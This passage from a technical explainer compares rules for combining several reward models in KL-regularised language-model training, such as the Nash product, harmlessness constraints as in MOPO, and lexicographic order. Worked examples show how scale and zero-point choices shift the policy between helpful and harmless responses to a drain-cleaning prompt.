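One rule needs a zero point for each reward but no common scale. A response's gain over the reference response y₀ on dimension k is g_k = r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y₀). For responses whose gains are all positive, the rule raises each gain to the power of its dimension's weight and multiplies the results. John Nash proposed such a product in 1950 for bargaining, where the zero point is what each side gets if they fail to agree.

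Multiplying reward k by a_k multiplies every response's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. To make the KL-regularised policy independent of the scales too, the developer should train on the logarithm of the product,

Σ w_k log g_k.

The scale then adds w_k log a_k, which is the same for every response to a given prompt and cancels like any other shift, even if the scale varies by prompt.

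The earlier argument also shows that no other continuous rule has this property. Taking logarithms of the gains turns unknown scales into unknown shifts, and only a weighted sum gives the same ranking whatever those shifts are. Economists call a product of powers like this a Cobb–Douglas function. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, reaches the same form for the different problem of combining several observers' comparisons of people's utilities when ratios of utility are meaningful.

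The position of each dimension's zero point must be known, even if all dimensions share the same one. If each dimension k has its own scale a_k, adding 1 to every reward and then multiplying by a_k gives a_k r_k + a_k, so the common shift becomes a separate shift of a_k in each dimension. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that not knowing a shared zero point is then equivalent to not knowing separate ones, so a single dimension again decides everything.

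The choice of reference response therefore strongly affects the trained policy. In the drain example, if the reference is a useless answer that also suggests a dangerous mixture and scores −1 on both dimensions, the gains are (2, 1) for A, (1.9, 1.9) for B and (1, 2) for C. With β and both weights equal to 1, the products are 2, 3.61 and 2, and the trained policy gives the responses probabilities of 26%, 47% and 26%. If the reference scored −0.1 on both dimensions instead, the products would be 0.11, 1 and 0.11, and B would get 82%. A response that only matches the reference on some dimension gets a probability of zero, however well it scores on the others, and small errors in a gain near zero have large effects.

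### Constraints

A developer may find it easier to set a minimum for harmlessness than to decide how much helpfulness it is worth. The developer can then maximise

E[r_1] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[r_2(x, y) − r_2(x, y₀)] ≥ 0,

which requires the policy to be at least as harmless on average as the reference responses. The solution has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r_1(x, y) + λ r_2(x, y))/β),

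where λ is zero if the policy meets the constraint without help, and otherwise just large enough to meet it. This is the policy for a weighted sum, with the constraint choosing the weight.

Suppose the reference response for the drain prompt has a harmlessness of 0.8, and β = 1. The constraint then requires λ = 1.67, and the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 14%, 58% and 28%. Tripling every harmlessness score, including the reference's, lowers λ to 0.56 and leaves the policy unchanged. Tripling the helpfulness scores changes the probabilities to 12%, 81% and 7%, but tripling β as well restores the original policy. Both policies satisfy the constraint only on average, so the model still gives dangerous instructions without warnings about one time in eight.

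*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) places the constraints on choice probabilities. Its method is called MOPO, a name that Xiong and Singh also use for projection. For one primary objective, the method maximises the probability that raters prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the corresponding probability for every other objective above a threshold. The optimum again tilts the reference policy towards responses with a high weighted sum, this time of win probabilities. The multiplier for an objective rises if the policy falls below that objective's threshold.

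A win probability threshold of 50% has a clear meaning, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues ask what a request for "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. Win probabilities don't require a Bradley–Terry model and have no unknown zero or unit, but they still depend on the raters. Less careful raters bring every win probability closer to 50%, which makes a threshold of 70% harder to reach even when the responses are the same.

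Unlike this description, the practical algorithm applies each threshold to a pessimistic estimate of the win probability, to guard against estimation errors. It also sets the thresholds automatically, at a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved. If that fraction were 0.9 and the policy only just met each new threshold, five updates would lower a threshold of 50% to about 30%. A developer who wants a firm minimum would have to keep the threshold fixed.

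Agnihotri and colleagues argue for constraints using an artificial example, which Agnihotri's thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, also uses against MODPO. Each prompt is a number x between 0 and 1, and the policy responds with a number y in the same range. Policies trained on a weighted sum of the rewards miss large parts of the Pareto front, while choosing the y that maximises one reward subject to a minimum for the other comes close to the front.

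In one version, the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). Both are convex in y, so any weighted sum is highest at y = 0 or y = 1 and misses every value in between. Convexity also means that a policy that picks 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise has higher averages on both rewards than one that always picks y. The values in between are therefore Pareto-optimal only if the policy can't randomise. In the other version, both rewards are concave in y, and the best y for the weighted sum passes through every Pareto-optimal value as the weights vary. Any gap must then come from training, the KL penalty or trying too few weights.

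One of the tests on language models had three objectives and used Zephyr-7b-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model. In the table, PARM is a method that trains a single model to take the user's weights as input.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
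| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

With three rewards, MOPO beat MODPO on all of them but did not dominate PARM, which scored higher on harmlessness. With two objectives and the small model phi-1.5, MOPO scored 0.29 on helpfulness and 0.26 on harmlessness, compared with 0.28 and 0.24 for PARM. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations across runs, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.05.

The large gap between MOPO and MODPO, like the gains from changing weights during training, is not evidence against the weighted sum as an objective. MODPO either failed to reach its optimum or stayed closer to the reference policy. MOPO regularly replaces its reference policy with a recent version of the trained policy, so it can move further from the original model than a method with a fixed reference.

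### Lexicographic order

A lexicographic rule, which uses lower-priority dimensions only to break ties, needs neither zero points nor scales, because any strictly increasing transformation of a reward leaves the rule's ranking unchanged. A developer could therefore apply it using only error-free comparisons on each dimension.

The drawback of a lexicographic ordering is that no gain on a lower dimension can make up for even the slightest loss on a higher one. If helpfulness ranks first in the drain example, A wins by 0.1 on helpfulness despite B's 0.9 advantage in harmlessness. Learned rewards almost never tie exactly, so the second dimension would hardly ever affect the choice.

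Suppose a developer ranks responses by helpfulness and uses harmlessness only to break ties. Treating small differences in helpfulness as ties would give harmlessness more influence, but the developer would need to know the scale of the helpfulness reward to decide which differences are small. The resulting ranking can also contain cycles. For example, suppose differences in helpfulness below 0.1 count as ties, and three responses have helpfulness scores of 0, 0.06 and 0.12 and harmlessness scores of 2, 1 and 0. Then the first beats the second and the second beats the third on harmlessness, but the third beats the first on helpfulness.

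A lexicographic ranking also lacks the gap sizes that KL-regularised training uses.

### One prompt under seven rules

The last table shows the result of applying each rule to the drain prompt, first with the original scores and then with every harmlessness score tripled. The log-sigmoid, p-norm, worst-dimension and Nash rules use the reference response that scores −1 on both dimensions, and the constraint uses the reference response with a harmlessness score of 0.8. The p-norm has p = 1/2 and weights of 1/2, and all other weights are 1. β is 1 for every rule except the lexicographic one, which has no KL penalty.

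| Rule | Needs zero points | Needs scales | A, B, C originally | A, B, C with harmlessness × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | Yes | 24%, 53%, 24% | 5%, 62%, 34% |
| Log-sigmoid of centred rewards | Yes | Yes, in log-odds | 31%, 37%, 31% | 34%, 36%, 30% |
| p-norm | Yes | Yes | 28%, 44%, 28% | 18%, 52%, 30% |
| Worst dimension | Yes | Yes | 22%, 55%, 22% | 44%, 40%, 16% |
| Nash product | Yes | No | 26%, 47%, 26% | 26%, 47%, 26% |
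| Constraint on harmlessness | For harmlessness | No, if β is tuned | 14%, 58%, 28% | 14%, 58%, 28% |
| Lexicographic, helpfulness first | No | No | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The same error in scale can push the policy in opposite directions under different combination rules. Tripling the harmlessness scores makes full instructions without warnings (A) much rarer under the weighted sum, because harmlessness gets more weight, but twice as common under the worst-dimension rule. All three responses now seem far more harmless than the reference, so helpfulness becomes the worst dimension for each, and A is the most helpful.
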